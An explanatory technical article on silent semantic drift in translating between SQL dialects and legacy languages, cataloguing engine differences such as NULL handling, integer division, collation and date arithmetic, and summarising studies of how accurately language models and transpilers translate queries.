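# Silent semantic drift when AI translates between formal languages and dialects

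## What counts as a faithful translation between formal languages?

Semantic drift, in the translation of computer code, is a difference in behaviour between a program and its translation that nobody intended. One character can cause it. Suppose a table holds two employees, aged 20 and 21, and somebody asks for their average age in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

`SELECT SUM(age) / COUNT(age) FROM EMP;`

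This query returns 20 on the database engines SQLite and PostgreSQL, but 20.5 on MySQL. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) uses a longer form of the example.

PostgreSQL and MySQL divide whole numbers differently, and both behave as documented. PostgreSQL's *Mathematical Functions and Operators* lists 5 / 2 as 2, because dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction. MySQL's *Arithmetic Operators* lists 3/5 as 0.60 and has a separate operator, DIV, for whole-number division. A translator that copies the slash unchanged therefore produces a query that runs but can return a believable but different result. The database company Firebolt warns customers moving from Snowflake, a rival system, that the same operator can cause a problem with no diagnostic and a result that is "plausible rather than obviously wrong". This kind of drift is called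 silent because it raises no compile error, runtime error or warning.

### Languages, dialects and tasks

A formal language, such as SQL, COBOL or Python, has rules exact enough for a machine to execute. The SQL standard leaves many behaviours to whoever builds the engine, so each engine has its own dialect, with its own syntax and sometimes its own meaning for shared syntax. Compilers for older programming languages have dialects too. The source is the program or query to be translated, together with the system that runs it, and the target is the translation together with its system. Both definitions include the system because the two texts in the example above are identical.

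People mostly translate between SQL dialects when they move an application to a new database. *RISE* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 50 widely used database systems and cites an estimate that dialect translation takes 20–40% of a migration budget.

Legacy modernization moves whole programs out of old languages. *LegacyTranslate* (2026) concerns a European financial institution with about 2.5 million lines of PL/SQL, Oracle's procedural database language, to convert to Java. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent around $750 million and five years converting its platform from COBOL to Java. Such costs explain much of the interest in using AI for this work.

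Spec-to-code starts from a description of what a program should do, so there may be no source program to be faithful to. Stanford's course page *LLMs and SQL* gives two valid queries for the request "Users who don't listen to Taylor Swift". One finds users who have listened to something else, or to nothing, and returns four people. The other finds users who have never played a Taylor Swift song and returns one. The English wording doesn't determine which is right. In the other two tasks, the running source program can usually serve as the reference, which provides the right answers for tests, but in spec-to-code somebody has to supply the reference separately.

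### Semantic equivalence and the choices inside it

The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026) sets the usual goal for translation: the target must produce identical results to the source for any given input. This is semantic equivalence. Written out a little more fully, with S for the source and T for the target, it reads:

S(x) ≈ T(c(x)) for every x in D

Here D is the set of permitted inputs, c converts an input into the form that the target system stores, and ≈ means "the same in every respect that counts as observable". Somebody has to choose D, c and ≈, and two careful people who choose differently can disagree about whether a translation is correct.

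For a query, the input is the entire content of the database, so D is the set of databases that obey the declared constraints. Ke, Li and Li (2026), in *Logos*, work through an example from the forum software Discourse. The original query selects active users whose identifiers appear in the membership list of group 8861. The rewritten query joins the user table to the membership table instead. If the same person could appear twice in the group, the join would return that person twice and the original only once. The schema forbids duplicate memberships, so the two queries agree on every database in D. If a migration team forgot to recreate that constraint on the new system, the queries would no longer be guaranteed to agree, even though neither had changed.

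For programs, the permitted inputs are often a range of numbers, which can be narrower than the range the program accepts. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) checks COBOL programs against Python translations over bounded inputs, and gives 0 to 10 million as an example for financial amounts. A COBOL field with eight digits before the decimal point holds values up to 99,999,999.99, so checking equivalence only over the smaller range would leave about nine tenths of the field's possible values unexamined. That may be sensible for a household's tax return but much less so for a bank's ledger.

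The conversion c is easy to overlook because it happens before the translated code runs. COBOL commonly stores money as exact decimal digits, while Python's ordinary number type stores binary approximations and cannot represent ten cents exactly. Blain therefore maps every numeric COBOL field to Python's separate decimal type. A team that used the ordinary type instead could translate each line of logic correctly and still get different totals, and could not tell from the totals alone whether the data or the code caused the difference.

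Most of the disagreement is about what counts as observable. For database queries, the first question is whether repeated rows matter. *A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics* (2020) contrasts two conventions. Under set semantics, two queries agree if the same rows appear in both results, however often, while bag semantics also requires the number of copies to match. A list of payments to make needs bag semantics, because identical rows can be separate payments.

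Row order is harder to judge because SQL doesn't guarantee one unless the query specifies it. *VeriEQL* (2024), a tool for comparing queries, treats results as bags (unordered collections that can contain duplicates) by default and as ordered lists when the queries sort them. It also ignores column names, which matters only if a program that uses the results looks up columns by name.

A faithful translation may also need to preserve numeric precision. PostgreSQL's manual shows the result of 5.0 / 2 as 2.5 followed by fifteen zeros. MySQL by default adds four decimal places to those of the first operand, so it returns 2.50000. These results are equal as numbers but differ as text. Legacy programs often write fixed-width files that other programs read by position, so the exact output bytes are observable there. For 1.0 / 3, the two engines keep different numbers of decimal places, so the results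 differ even as numbers.

Ke and colleagues treat a runtime failure as one possible outcome of a query, so a target that returns a value where the source would have failed is not equivalent to the source. Some code returns nothing but changes what the database holds, so Xie and colleagues require the same stored state afterwards as well as the same query results.

### When "the same" is too strict or too loose

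Suppose a query asks for any 20 rows and 21 qualify. SQL permits 21 different answers, one for each row left out. Which one an engine returns depends on its storage and execution plan, so the same query run twice could fail a test that requires identical output. Ke and colleagues handle this by comparing the complete sets of legal outcomes, and they count two queries as different only if one allows an outcome that the other cannot match. An and Rigger instead count two ambiguous queries as inequivalent when their results differ in practice, arguing that observable results are what matter in debugging and dialect translation.

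Both positions seem defensible, for different users. Someone tuning a database wants the freedom that SQL allows. But if a monthly report has shown the same 20 customers for ten years because the old engine happened to read them in that order, its owner will regard a new list as a fault in the migration.

Compiler researchers met this problem earlier. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) first considers requiring the source and compiled programs to have exactly the same set of observable behaviours, but finds this too strong to use. C leaves the order of evaluation open in many expressions, and a compiler has to pick one, so the compiled program may have only some of the behaviours the source permits. A weaker requirement, called refinement, is that the source must permit every behaviour of the compiled program. According to *Combining Small-Step and Big-Step Semantics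 to Verify Loop Optimizations* (2026), a compiler may also replace undefined behaviour in the source with something else, but must leave everything observable before that point unchanged.

An even looser standard is to preserve only the specification. In Leroy's example, the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7, and the target program prints 11. The target meets the specification, but its behaviour differs from the source's. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone relied on the program printing 7.

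Users of old systems often want something in between, and frequently nobody has written down what. If a payroll program has rounded the wrong way since 1987, an equivalent translation will too. Some owners would like that fixed, while others need it kept because pension records already contain the wrongly rounded figures. *AgentModernize* (2026), a modernization system built from several language-model agents, takes its expected answers from a behavioural specification rather than directly from the legacy code, to avoid testing a translation against itself. As a result, its tests don't check quirks missing from the specification, even those somebody depends on.

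### Silent drift and other failures

Most translation failures are easier to notice than a wrong average. *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into code that does not compile, code that compiles but crashes, code that never finishes, and code that finishes but fails a test. Silent drift belongs with the last group, except that there may be no test that catches it.

An and Rigger examined 867 SQL translations from SQLite to MySQL or PostgreSQL in PARROT, a benchmark whose translations serve as the answer key for grading other translators. Of these, 171 failed to execute, and another 73, or 8.4%, ran but returned something different from the source. These silent differences made up 44 of the 76 faulty MySQL translations but only 29 of the 168 faulty PostgreSQL ones. PostgreSQL rejects many mixtures of text and numbers that MySQL converts automatically, so more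 mistakes produce errors in PostgreSQL. The 8.4% slightly overstates drift because some of the PostgreSQL cases come from queries with no single right answer, which An and Rigger's strict rule counts as differences.

Drift that comes with a warning is a borderline case of silent drift. SQLGlot is an open-source transpiler, a program that translates code using handwritten rules. When it meets a construct that the target dialect lacks, it may print a warning and then makes a best-effort translation. In one documented case, it drops the accuracy setting from an approximate count. Strictly speaking, this drift is not silent, but in practice it is if nobody reads the log. Users can set the tool to raise an error instead.

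Two other things can be mistaken for drift. A team may change behaviour on purpose, say by replacing binary arithmetic with exact decimals, in which case the outputs should differ. Or a bug in the source may survive into the target, in which case the translation is faithful even though the program is wrong. Comparing outputs flags the deliberate change and misses the old bug, so someone who knows what the system is for has to interpret the results.

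### How transpilers and language models translate

A transpiler parses the source into a tree that represents its structure, applies rewrite rules to the parts that match, and prints the result in the target language. Xie and colleagues count about 1,900 lines of code in the transpiler SQLGlot for translating MySQL to PostgreSQL alone. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace an error to the rule responsible. Translation fails when a rule is missing or wrong. Xie and colleagues tried a 42-line query containing a full outer join, which keeps unmatched rows from both tables. Two other tools, jOOQ and SQLines, didn't support it. SQLGlot had a rule for it, but the rule produced UNION ALL, which keeps duplicate rows, instead of the correct UNION, which removes them. A wrong rule causes the same error in every query it applies to, but correcting the rule fixes the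 error in all of them.

A language model has no such rules. It predicts likely target code from patterns in the code and text of its training data, so it can handle constructs that no rule covers. Its output also tends to read more naturally. But it regenerates the whole query and can change parts that were already valid on the target. In 44 failed translations by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both now old models, Xie and colleagues found shortened grouping lists (GROUP BY a, b, c became GROUP BY a, b), altered column names and constants, and a sum of sums reduced to a plain sum. When the researchers removed everything unrelated to the dialect and asked again, 38.64% of the errors disappeared.

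In 2020, Lachaux and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained a model called TransCoder to translate between C++, Java and Python, using public code with no paired examples of the same program in two languages. They also changed how the field scores translations. Earlier work had mostly measured how closely the text of a translation resembled a human-written answer. Lachaux and colleagues ran both programs and compared their outputs, a measure they named computational accuracy. Only 3.1% of TransCoder's translations from C++ to Java matched the human answer exactly, but 60.9% returned the expected outputs.

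Three years later Pan and colleagues tested seven models on 43,379 translations and found average success rates from 2.1% to 47.3% (GPT-4). Those rates are out of date, but the breakdown of the failures is still instructive. Of the failed translations, 77.8% did not compile, so the compiler caught them without extra checks. Another 13.4% compiled and ran to the end but gave wrong output, which the researchers caught only because they had tests to run.

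## Which differences between SQL dialects change results without an error?

Silent differences in query results mostly involve missing values, row order, arithmetic, text, type conversion, dates and duplicate rows. Sometimes two SQL engines give the same syntax different meanings, as with the slash in the average-age query. In other cases the engines agree, and the translator causes the difference by replacing one construct with another that only looks equivalent. Missing values cause drift in both ways. Results are for default settings unless stated otherwise.

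### NULL and three-valued logic

NULL marks a missing value. Nobody can tell whether a missing value equals 7, so in SQL the comparison NULL = 7 is neither true nor false but has a third truth value, unknown. Even NULL = NULL is unknown. AND and OR combine the three values as follows, and swapping A and B makes no difference:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
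| true | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

NOT swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. The table makes sense if "unknown" means "could be either". False AND unknown is false because the missing value can't change the result, but true AND unknown is unknown because the result depends on that value.

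A WHERE clause keeps a row only if its condition is true, so it drops rows for which the condition is unknown as well as those for which it is false. Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL* gives the example of `col = NULL OR NOT (col = NULL)`, which is not true for any row, even though it looks as if it must be true for all of them.

SQL doesn't apply this logic everywhere. EXISTS, which tests whether a subquery returns any rows, is always true or false. EXCEPT, which subtracts one result from another, treats two NULLs as the same value. *A Formal Semantics of SQL Queries, Its Validation, and Applications* (Guagliardo and Libkin, 2017) shows that queries using NOT IN, NOT EXISTS and EXCEPT to find values in one list but not another agree when the data has no NULLs, but can give three different answers when it does.

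### NOT IN and its usual rewrite

Suppose a system has users 5 and 7. Its list of revoked users contains 7 and also a NULL, perhaps because somebody saved an incomplete form. This query asks for the users who are not on the list:

```
SELECT id FROM users
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM revoked);
```

NOT IN is shorthand for a chain of "not equal" comparisons joined by AND, as PostgreSQL's *Row and Array Comparisons* explains. For user 5 the chain is 5 <> 7 AND 5 <> NULL, which is true AND unknown, and therefore unknown. For user 7 it is false AND unknown, which is false. WHERE drops both users, and the query returns no rows. A common rewrite is:

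```
SELECT id FROM users u WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM revoked r WHERE r.id = u.id);
```

For user 5, the subquery selects revoked rows whose identifier equals 5. The comparison with 7 is false and the comparison with NULL is unknown, so the subquery returns no rows, NOT EXISTS is true, and the query returns user 5. EXCEPT would also return user 5. If the users table also contained a NULL, NOT IN would still return nothing, NOT EXISTS would return 5 and NULL, and EXCEPT would return only 5.

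This drift can happen even when both engines follow the SQL standard exactly. The PostgreSQL blog boringSQL recommends NOT EXISTS as the default because it avoids this problem, so a language model trained on similar advice may well switch to it without being asked. The new result is probably what the query's author wanted. But if the query controls access, the translation lets in someone the original kept out, without anyone having decided to do so.

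Database developers are much more careful with this rewrite. They would like to run NOT IN as an anti-join, a fast operation that keeps each row that has no match. The commit message *Convert NOT IN sublinks to anti-joins when safe* (Guo, 2026) explains that PostgreSQL could not do so before because NOT IN has to discard a row when the comparison gives NULL, while an anti-join keeps it. The release notes for PostgreSQL 19, which came out on 19 November, list the conversion for cases where NULLs are not present (PostgreSQL, 2026). According to boringSQL, the engine must first prove that neither side of the comparison can be NULL and that the comparison operator cannot itself return NULL.

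Oracle's engine sometimes turns NOT IN into NOT EXISTS too, but it adds a function that makes up the difference. Oracle's *LNNVL* describes this function as true when a condition is false or unknown. A translator can get the same effect on other engines with ordinary conditions:

```
SELECT id FROM users u WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM revoked r
  WHERE r.id = u.id OR r.id IS NULL OR u.id IS NULL);
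```

This returns no rows for the example, as the original did. But it is clumsier than the version that changes the result, so a reviewer might be tempted to simplify it.

### Empty strings on Oracle

On most engines, an empty string is a known value that happens to contain no characters. Oracle treats it as NULL. Oracle's *Nulls* has long warned that this may change in a future release, but Modern SQL, a reference site that tracks the behaviour of different engines, still lists it for version 23.26.2. Consider an application that creates an account before anyone has given it a status:

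```
INSERT INTO accounts (id, status) VALUES (9, '');
SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE status <> 'blocked';
```

The same two lines of SQL give different results on Oracle and PostgreSQL. Oracle stores the empty string in account 9's status column as NULL. NULL <> 'blocked' is unknown, so the query leaves the account out. PostgreSQL stores the empty string unchanged, and it differs from 'blocked', so the query returns the account. If the result determines who may log in, a new account has to wait for a status on Oracle but can log in immediately on PostgreSQL.

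Comparing the two systems on copied data could easily miss this. The old accounts already contain NULL, so if the copy preserves NULLs, both systems exclude those accounts. The difference appears only when the application writes a new row with an empty string to the target. One fix is to filter on `NULLIF(status, '') <> 'blocked'`, which turns the empty string back into NULL before the comparison.

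Progress' *Zero-length character strings* describes a tool that moves data into Oracle and by default stores each empty string as a single space. Account 9 would then pass the filter because its status is not NULL, but that status would be one character long instead of empty. MariaDB's *EMPTY_STRING_IS_NULL* describes a compatibility mode in which that database, a relative of MySQL, treats empty strings as NULL. The same translation to MariaDB can therefore be right or wrong depending on a setting that isn't in the query.

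Dialects also differ in how uniqueness rules treat NULLs. PostgreSQL allows several NULLs in a column declared UNIQUE, while SQL Server allows only one. Modern SQL notes that the 2016 edition of the standard permitted several and that the 2023 edition leaves the default to the engine. A UNIQUE column moved from SQL Server to PostgreSQL therefore stops rejecting a second row with a NULL, and the change shows up only when such a row arrives.

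### Row order

PostgreSQL sorts NULL as if it were larger than every other value, while MySQL and SQLite sort it as smaller. In a full listing, the rows with missing values merely move from one end to the other. If the query also has a LIMIT, which cuts the result off after a given number of rows, the engines return different data:

```
SELECT id FROM tasks
ORDER BY due_date LIMIT 1;
```

Suppose task 1 has no due date and task 2 is due on 3 March. A query that sorts tasks by due date, earliest first, and keeps only the first row returns task 2 in PostgreSQL and task 1 in MySQL. Writing NULLS LAST explicitly would have been safer. MySQL doesn't support those keywords, as *Cracking SQL Barriers* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out, so it would have rejected the query. On MySQL, `ORDER BY due_date IS NULL, due_date` puts the missing dates last.

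Ties are less predictable:

```
SELECT name FROM runners
ORDER BY seconds LIMIT 1;
```

If Ana and Ben both finished in 61 seconds, either engine may return either name, and the result can change when someone adds an index. Adding a unique column to the ORDER BY fixes this, but only if the team also changes the source query.

### Arithmetic

The slash causes drift only when there is a remainder:

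```
SELECT 7 / 2 AS a,
       8 / 2 AS b;
```

For the integer divisions 7 / 2 and 8 / 2, PostgreSQL returns 3 and 4, while MySQL returns 3.5000 and 4.0000. A test that divided only even numbers by 2 would miss the difference, because the results would be numerically equal. When translating from PostgreSQL to MySQL, the translator should use DIV. When translating from MySQL to PostgreSQL, it should convert one of the numbers to a decimal before dividing.

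Division by zero can turn an error into a believable answer:

```
SELECT AVG(revenue / visits)
FROM shops;
```

Suppose a query averages revenue per visit across three shops, which took 100.00, 90.00 and 40.00 from 50, 30 and 0 visits. PostgreSQL stops with a division-by-zero error at the third shop. MySQL and SQLite make the third quotient NULL, and because AVG ignores NULLs, they return 2.5, the average for the other two shops. MySQL records a warning, which an application has to request separately, and SQLite gives no warning.

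The four decimal places that MySQL adds when it divides are plenty for most prices but not for very small ones:

```
SELECT fee / units AS unit_fee
FROM batches;
```

Dividing a fee of 0.01 by 300 units returns 0.000033 in MySQL, while PostgreSQL returns 0.0000333333..., to at least 16 significant digits. If a billing program multiplies the result by 10 million units, it charges 330 with MySQL and about 333.33 with PostgreSQL. Such differences are fairly common. Zhou and colleagues used the transpiler SQLGlot to translate 27 standard benchmark queries from PostgreSQL to MySQL, and 6 gave different results because of internal differences between the engines, such as numeric precision.

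### Text and type conversion

Two vertical bars join pieces of text in standard SQL. In MySQL, they mean OR:

```
SELECT first_name || last_name
FROM staff;
```

In PostgreSQL, `'Ada' || 'Lovelace'` returns `AdaLovelace`. MySQL returns 0 because it treats `||` as a logical OR by default and converts both names to numbers. Text without leading digits becomes 0, which counts as false. MySQL raises warnings when this happens, and its `PIPES_AS_CONCAT` setting makes `||` join strings, as in standard SQL.

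The obvious replacement, the CONCAT function, handles NULL differently across dialects. Zhou and colleagues note that CONCAT('hello', NULL) returns "hello" on PostgreSQL but NULL on MySQL. PostgreSQL's || operator returns NULL when either side is NULL, so MySQL's CONCAT is a faithful translation of that operator but not of PostgreSQL's function of the same name. Oracle's || operator treats NULL as an empty string, according to Modern SQL.

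Comparison of text depends on the collation, the rules that decide which characters count as equal and how they sort:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM users
WHERE name = 'zoe';
```

If a table contains the names zoe, Zoe and Zoë, a query that counts rows where the name equals 'zoe' returns 1 in PostgreSQL and 3 in MySQL. MySQL's default collation since version 8.0 ignores case and accents. The same rule affects grouping, joins and uniqueness checks, so two customers that PostgreSQL lists separately can become one line in a MySQL report.

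When a query compares text with a number, the engine may convert one of them without being asked:

```
SELECT id FROM parts
WHERE code < 9;
```

Suppose `code` is a text column, one part has the code 10, and a query selects parts where `code < 9`. MySQL converts the code to a number and leaves the part out, because 10 is not less than 9. SQLite converts the 9 to text and compares character by character, so it returns the part, because 1 comes before 9. PostgreSQL reports an error because the types don't match, which is the most useful outcome for someone checking a migration.

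Even an explicit conversion may not be portable:

```
SELECT CAST(price AS INTEGER)
FROM parts;
```

When converting a price of 2.7 to an integer, PostgreSQL rounds it to 3, while SQLite drops the fraction and returns 2. Functions can also convert values implicitly, as MOD does in IBM's Informix. Emani, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Horizon* that language models mistranslate this function.

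### Dates and time zones

Adding one to a date looks harmless:

```
SELECT due_date + 1
FROM tasks;
```

When a query adds 1 to the date 31 January 2026, PostgreSQL returns 1 February. MySQL converts the date to the number 20260131 and returns 20260132. Until the last day of the month, the MySQL result looks like the next day's date written without hyphens, so a program that accepts dates in that form would work until then.

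The current date depends on the time zone as well as the clock:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE order_date = CURRENT_DATE;
```

SQLite returns CURRENT_DATE in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while PostgreSQL uses the session's time zone. At 8 p.m. on 31 December in New York, a query for the number of orders dated CURRENT_DATE counts those of 31 December in a PostgreSQL session set to local time. In SQLite, the same query counts the orders of 1 January, of which there are probably none. At 10 a.m., both would count the same day's orders.

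### Full outer joins and duplicate rows

MySQL has no full outer join, so a translator has to build one from a left join, which keeps all rows of the first table, and a right join, which keeps all rows of the second. Xie and colleagues faulted SQLGlot for combining the two with UNION ALL instead of UNION, but UNION isn't always correct either. Take this source query:

```
SELECT a.x, b.x
FROM a FULL OUTER JOIN b ON a.x = b.x;
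```

The number of rows depends on the data and on how the translator combines the two joins:

| Values in a | Values in b | Full outer join (PostgreSQL) | With UNION ALL (MySQL) | With UNION (MySQL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3 rows | 4 rows | 3 rows |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 2 rows | 4 rows | 1 row |

UNION ALL keeps every row from both joins, so each matched pair appears twice. UNION removes those extra copies, but it also removes duplicates that belong in the result. UNION is safe when the output includes a unique identifier from each table, because the correct result then has no duplicate rows. Otherwise, the translator should use UNION ALL and restrict the right join to rows without a match by adding `WHERE a.x IS NULL`. This returns three rows for the first set of values and two for the second.

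### Comparing the written standard with running engines

The SQL standard is written in ordinary English, and vendors interpret parts of it differently. Guagliardo and Libkin wrote a formal semantics for part of SQL, which mathematically defines the table a query returns on any database. It specifies how many copies of each row appear and uses the three-valued logic described above. It covers subqueries, NULLs and set operations, but not aggregates such as SUM.

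A definition like this could be precise and still not match any real engine, so Guagliardo and Libkin tested theirs by implementing it in Python. They generated 100,000 random queries, each with its own random database of up to 50 rows per table. They modelled the queries on those of a standard benchmark, with at most six tables per block and three levels of nesting. They then ran every query on PostgreSQL and Oracle, and the column names, column order, rows and number of copies of each row always matched the Python program's output.

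They matched because the researchers had first made a small adjustment for each engine. One adjustment concerned subqueries that produce two columns with the same name. The standard forbids `SELECT *` from such a subquery but allows it inside EXISTS, where the columns don't matter. PostgreSQL accepts it in both places, so the researchers dropped a rule from its version of the definition. Oracle raised errors on some of the random queries because of the duplicate names, and its version of the definition predicted each error. The method thus identifies specific rules that one engine follows and another doesn't.

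The perfect match is strong evidence that the two engines share core logic, including the treatment of NULL. It provides little evidence about most of the differences in this section, because every column in the experiment contained whole numbers and the queries did no arithmetic or sorting. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) later put a semantics of this kind into a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and it uses the same three-query example with NOT IN, NOT EXISTS and EXCEPT.

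Guagliardo and Libkin also proved that any query in their fragment of SQL has an equivalent that uses only true and false, with explicit tests for NULL instead of a third truth value. Query logic from that fragment can therefore be translated faithfully into a language such as Java, whose conditions have two values, but the translation must include those extra tests.

Lin, Chen and colleagues report a more optimistic result in *DLBENCH*, a benchmark for SQL translation. They sampled 100 queries that conform to the 1992 SQL standard, ran them on seven engines and found consistent behaviour every time. Their conclusion that such discrepancies are statistically insignificant seems too strong. Even for a random sample, 100 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a query can return the same result on every engine with one set of data but different results with another.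 The average-age query also conforms to the 1992 standard. Lin and colleagues removed conforming queries from their benchmark to concentrate on dialect-specific syntax, so their filter would have discarded the kind of query that runs on every engine but means different things on different ones.

Whether anyone notices a difference depends on the rows in the database. For each difference, the table below lists the data a test would need to reveal it.

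| Difference | Engines | Visible symptom | Data needed to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT IN rewritten as NOT EXISTS | Any | Rows appear that the source left out | A NULL in the list or in the tested column |
| Empty string stored as NULL | Oracle, PostgreSQL | New rows pass a "not equal" filter | An empty string written after the move |
| Position of NULLs, with LIMIT | PostgreSQL, MySQL | Different rows at the top | A NULL in the sort column |
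| Ties, with LIMIT | Any | A different row, possibly varying between runs | Equal sort values at the cut-off |
| Whole-number division | PostgreSQL, MySQL | Fractions appear or vanish | Numbers that leave a remainder |
| Division by zero | PostgreSQL, SQLite | An average over fewer rows instead of an error | A zero divisor |
| Decimal places after division | PostgreSQL, MySQL | Totals slightly off | A very small quotient that a program multiplies later |
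| Two vertical bars | PostgreSQL, MySQL | 0 or 1 in place of text | Almost any text |
| CONCAT with NULL | PostgreSQL, MySQL | The whole text disappears | A NULL in one part |
| Collation | PostgreSQL, MySQL | More matches, fewer distinct values | Names that differ only in case or accents |
| Text compared with a number | MySQL, SQLite | Different rows pass the filter | Numbers of different lengths stored as text |
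| Conversion to a whole number | PostgreSQL, SQLite | Results differ by one | A fraction of one half or more |
| Date plus one | PostgreSQL, MySQL | A number instead of a date | The last day of a month, if the program accepts dates without hyphens |
| Current date | PostgreSQL, SQLite | Rows from the wrong day | A run while the local date differs from the UTC date |
| Full outer join built with UNION ALL | PostgreSQL, MySQL | Too many rows | Any matching pair |
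| Full outer join built with UNION | PostgreSQL, MySQL | Too few rows | Identical rows in the original result |

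## How often do language models mistranslate SQL, and in what ways?

Published error rates depend heavily on the choice of queries. GPT-4o translated 76% of queries correctly in one study and 22% in another, and the transpiler SQLGlot has scored from 0% to 97%. Among translations that run on the target engine without an error, the share that return wrong results varies less, from 6% to 21% in the studies that report enough to calculate it.

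Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, so the kinds of mistake deserve more attention than the exact rates.

### GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on 143 translations

In one of the more careful experiments, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to translate 143 items. Ninety-nine were queries from TPC-DS, an industry benchmark of complex analytical queries, some more than 100 lines long. The models had to translate these from PostgreSQL to MySQL, and only 12 of the originals ran in MySQL unchanged. The other 44 items were stored procedures, which are small programs stored in the database that contain loops, conditions and error handling. The models had to translate these from PostgreSQL to Oracle.

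The researchers ran each translation and compared its results with those of the original SQL. If the results matched, they also checked by hand whether the two versions were equivalent.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o translated 109 of the 143 queries correctly (76.22%). Thirteen translations had syntax errors, and 21 ran but were not equivalent to the source. The researchers then ran the untranslated query on both engines and showed the model the resulting error or difference in results. They also had the model list the dialect-specific features before translating. With both kinds of help, GPT-4o reached 86.71%, with 7 syntax errors and 12 inequivalent translations, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 71.33% to 82.52%.

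The error feedback mainly reduced silent mistakes. When the researchers removed it but kept the list of features, GPT-4o's inequivalent translations rose from 12 to 18, while its syntax errors stayed at 7. Even so, more than 60% of GPT-4o's failures were silent both with and without help. That is a larger share than Pan and colleagues found for general programming languages, where compilers rejected over three quarters of faulty translations.

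### Damage to parts that needed no translation

The 44 failed translations mentioned earlier are the ones that the two models still got wrong with both kinds of help. In 17 of these, the model had changed something unrelated to the dialect. One such change was to drop a column from the grouping list, which can be hard to notice in the output:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales
GROUP BY region, shop;
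```

This query returns one total for each shop. Without `shop` in the last line, it returns one total for each region. MySQL accepts both versions, but the second returns fewer rows and larger totals under the same columns.

The models also reduced `Sum(Sum())` to `Sum()`. Analysts use the double sum, which can look like a mistake, to calculate running totals. The inner sum adds up each day's sales, and the outer one adds the days together. Without the outer sum, the report shows daily sales in a column that should show cumulative sales. The models also changed text constants, so that a filter looked for a different value. In other cases, they replaced an old-style list of tables with explicit joins, which is usually harmless, but got the join conditions wrong.

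The other 27 failures did concern the dialect. In 12 of them the model overlooked a construct that needed translating, and in one it misread a full outer join. The remaining 14 involved ROLLUP, which adds subtotals to a grouped result. PostgreSQL and MySQL both have it, with slightly different meanings. For example, PostgreSQL can roll up only some of the grouping columns:

```
GROUP BY region, ROLLUP (shop)      -- PostgreSQL
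GROUP BY region, shop WITH ROLLUP   -- MySQL
```

The first line produces a subtotal for each region. The second, which looks like a direct translation, also produces a grand total because MySQL rolls up the whole list. A program that sums the column would count all the sales one extra time.

Shortening the queries fixed 16 of these 27 failures, as well as all 17 in which the model had damaged something else. The other 11 were all DeepSeek-V3's attempts at ROLLUP. GPT-4o got ROLLUP wrong in long queries but right in short ones. For that model at least, query length seems to have been a bigger problem than missing knowledge of the dialect.

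### A short query that models still got wrong

Short queries are not always safe, as an example from Emani and colleagues shows. The source is in the dialect of IBM's Informix, and the target is T-SQL, the dialect of Microsoft's SQL Server:

```
SELECT MOD(mycol, 10) FROM mytable   -- Informix
SELECT mycol % 10 FROM mytable       -- T-SQL
```

Both lines compute a remainder after division by 10, but MOD first drops any fraction, while the percent sign keeps it. For 17.5, the source returns 7 and the translation returns 7.5. GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, all gave the faulty translation. When given mismatched outputs on sample data, they corrected it to `CAST(mycol AS INT) % 10`.

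The model needed no new information about either dialect to correct the translation, only evidence that something was wrong. The sample provided that evidence because it contained fractions. If the column had held only whole numbers, the two versions' results would have matched and nothing would have prompted the model to try again.

Emani and colleagues also guard against the unnecessary changes that Xie and colleagues observed. In their system, Horizon, a rule-based tool translates what it can and marks the rest for the language model. A separate check compares the versions and rejects the output if the model has edited anything the tool marked as correct. The check also blocks some improvements. The researchers saw models replace repeated queries inside a loop with a single faster join, but chose to forbid such edits because some would rest on false assumptions.

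### Translating a fragment and reusing the rule

Xie and colleagues built a system, RISE, that keeps the language model away from most of the query. It has four steps:

1. **Reduce the query.** RISE runs the source query on the target engine. If this causes an error or a different result, RISE deletes random branches of the query's syntax tree. It keeps a deletion only if the shorter query still runs on the source engine and still causes the same problem on the target. These deletions remove 91% of a query on average and take 16 seconds. A language model then trims what is left. In the 42-line query with a full outer join, only two lines remained.
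2. **Translate the fragment.** GPT-4o translates the short query, and RISE compares the results on the two engines. If they differ, the model tries again.
3. **Derive a rule.** RISE compares the syntax trees of the fragment and its translation to find the smallest part that differs. It then replaces specific names and values with placeholders. From `FETCH FIRST 100 ROWS ONLY` and `LIMIT 100`, for instance, it derives a rule that works for any number of rows.
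4. **Apply the rule.** RISE replaces the matching part of the original query and leaves the rest alone. If the target still gives an error or a different result, the process starts again with the next construct.

RISE translated 97 of the 99 queries (97.98%) and all 44 procedures correctly. GPT-4o with both kinds of help translated 90.91% of the queries and 77.27% of the procedures correctly. Without the reduction step, RISE's accuracy fell to 81.82% and 72.73%, so most of the benefit comes from showing the model less. Reusing rules also saves time. After about 57 queries, RISE had collected enough rules to produce correct translations faster than GPT-4o working on each query separately.

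These scores probably overstate RISE's performance somewhat, because Xie and colleagues had studied the models' failures on the same 143 items before they tested RISE on them. They also note that RISE's rules use only the text of the query, which matters for silent drift because `t1.c1 / t2.c2` doesn't show whether the columns hold whole numbers. RISE therefore can't reliably translate the slash in the average-age query.

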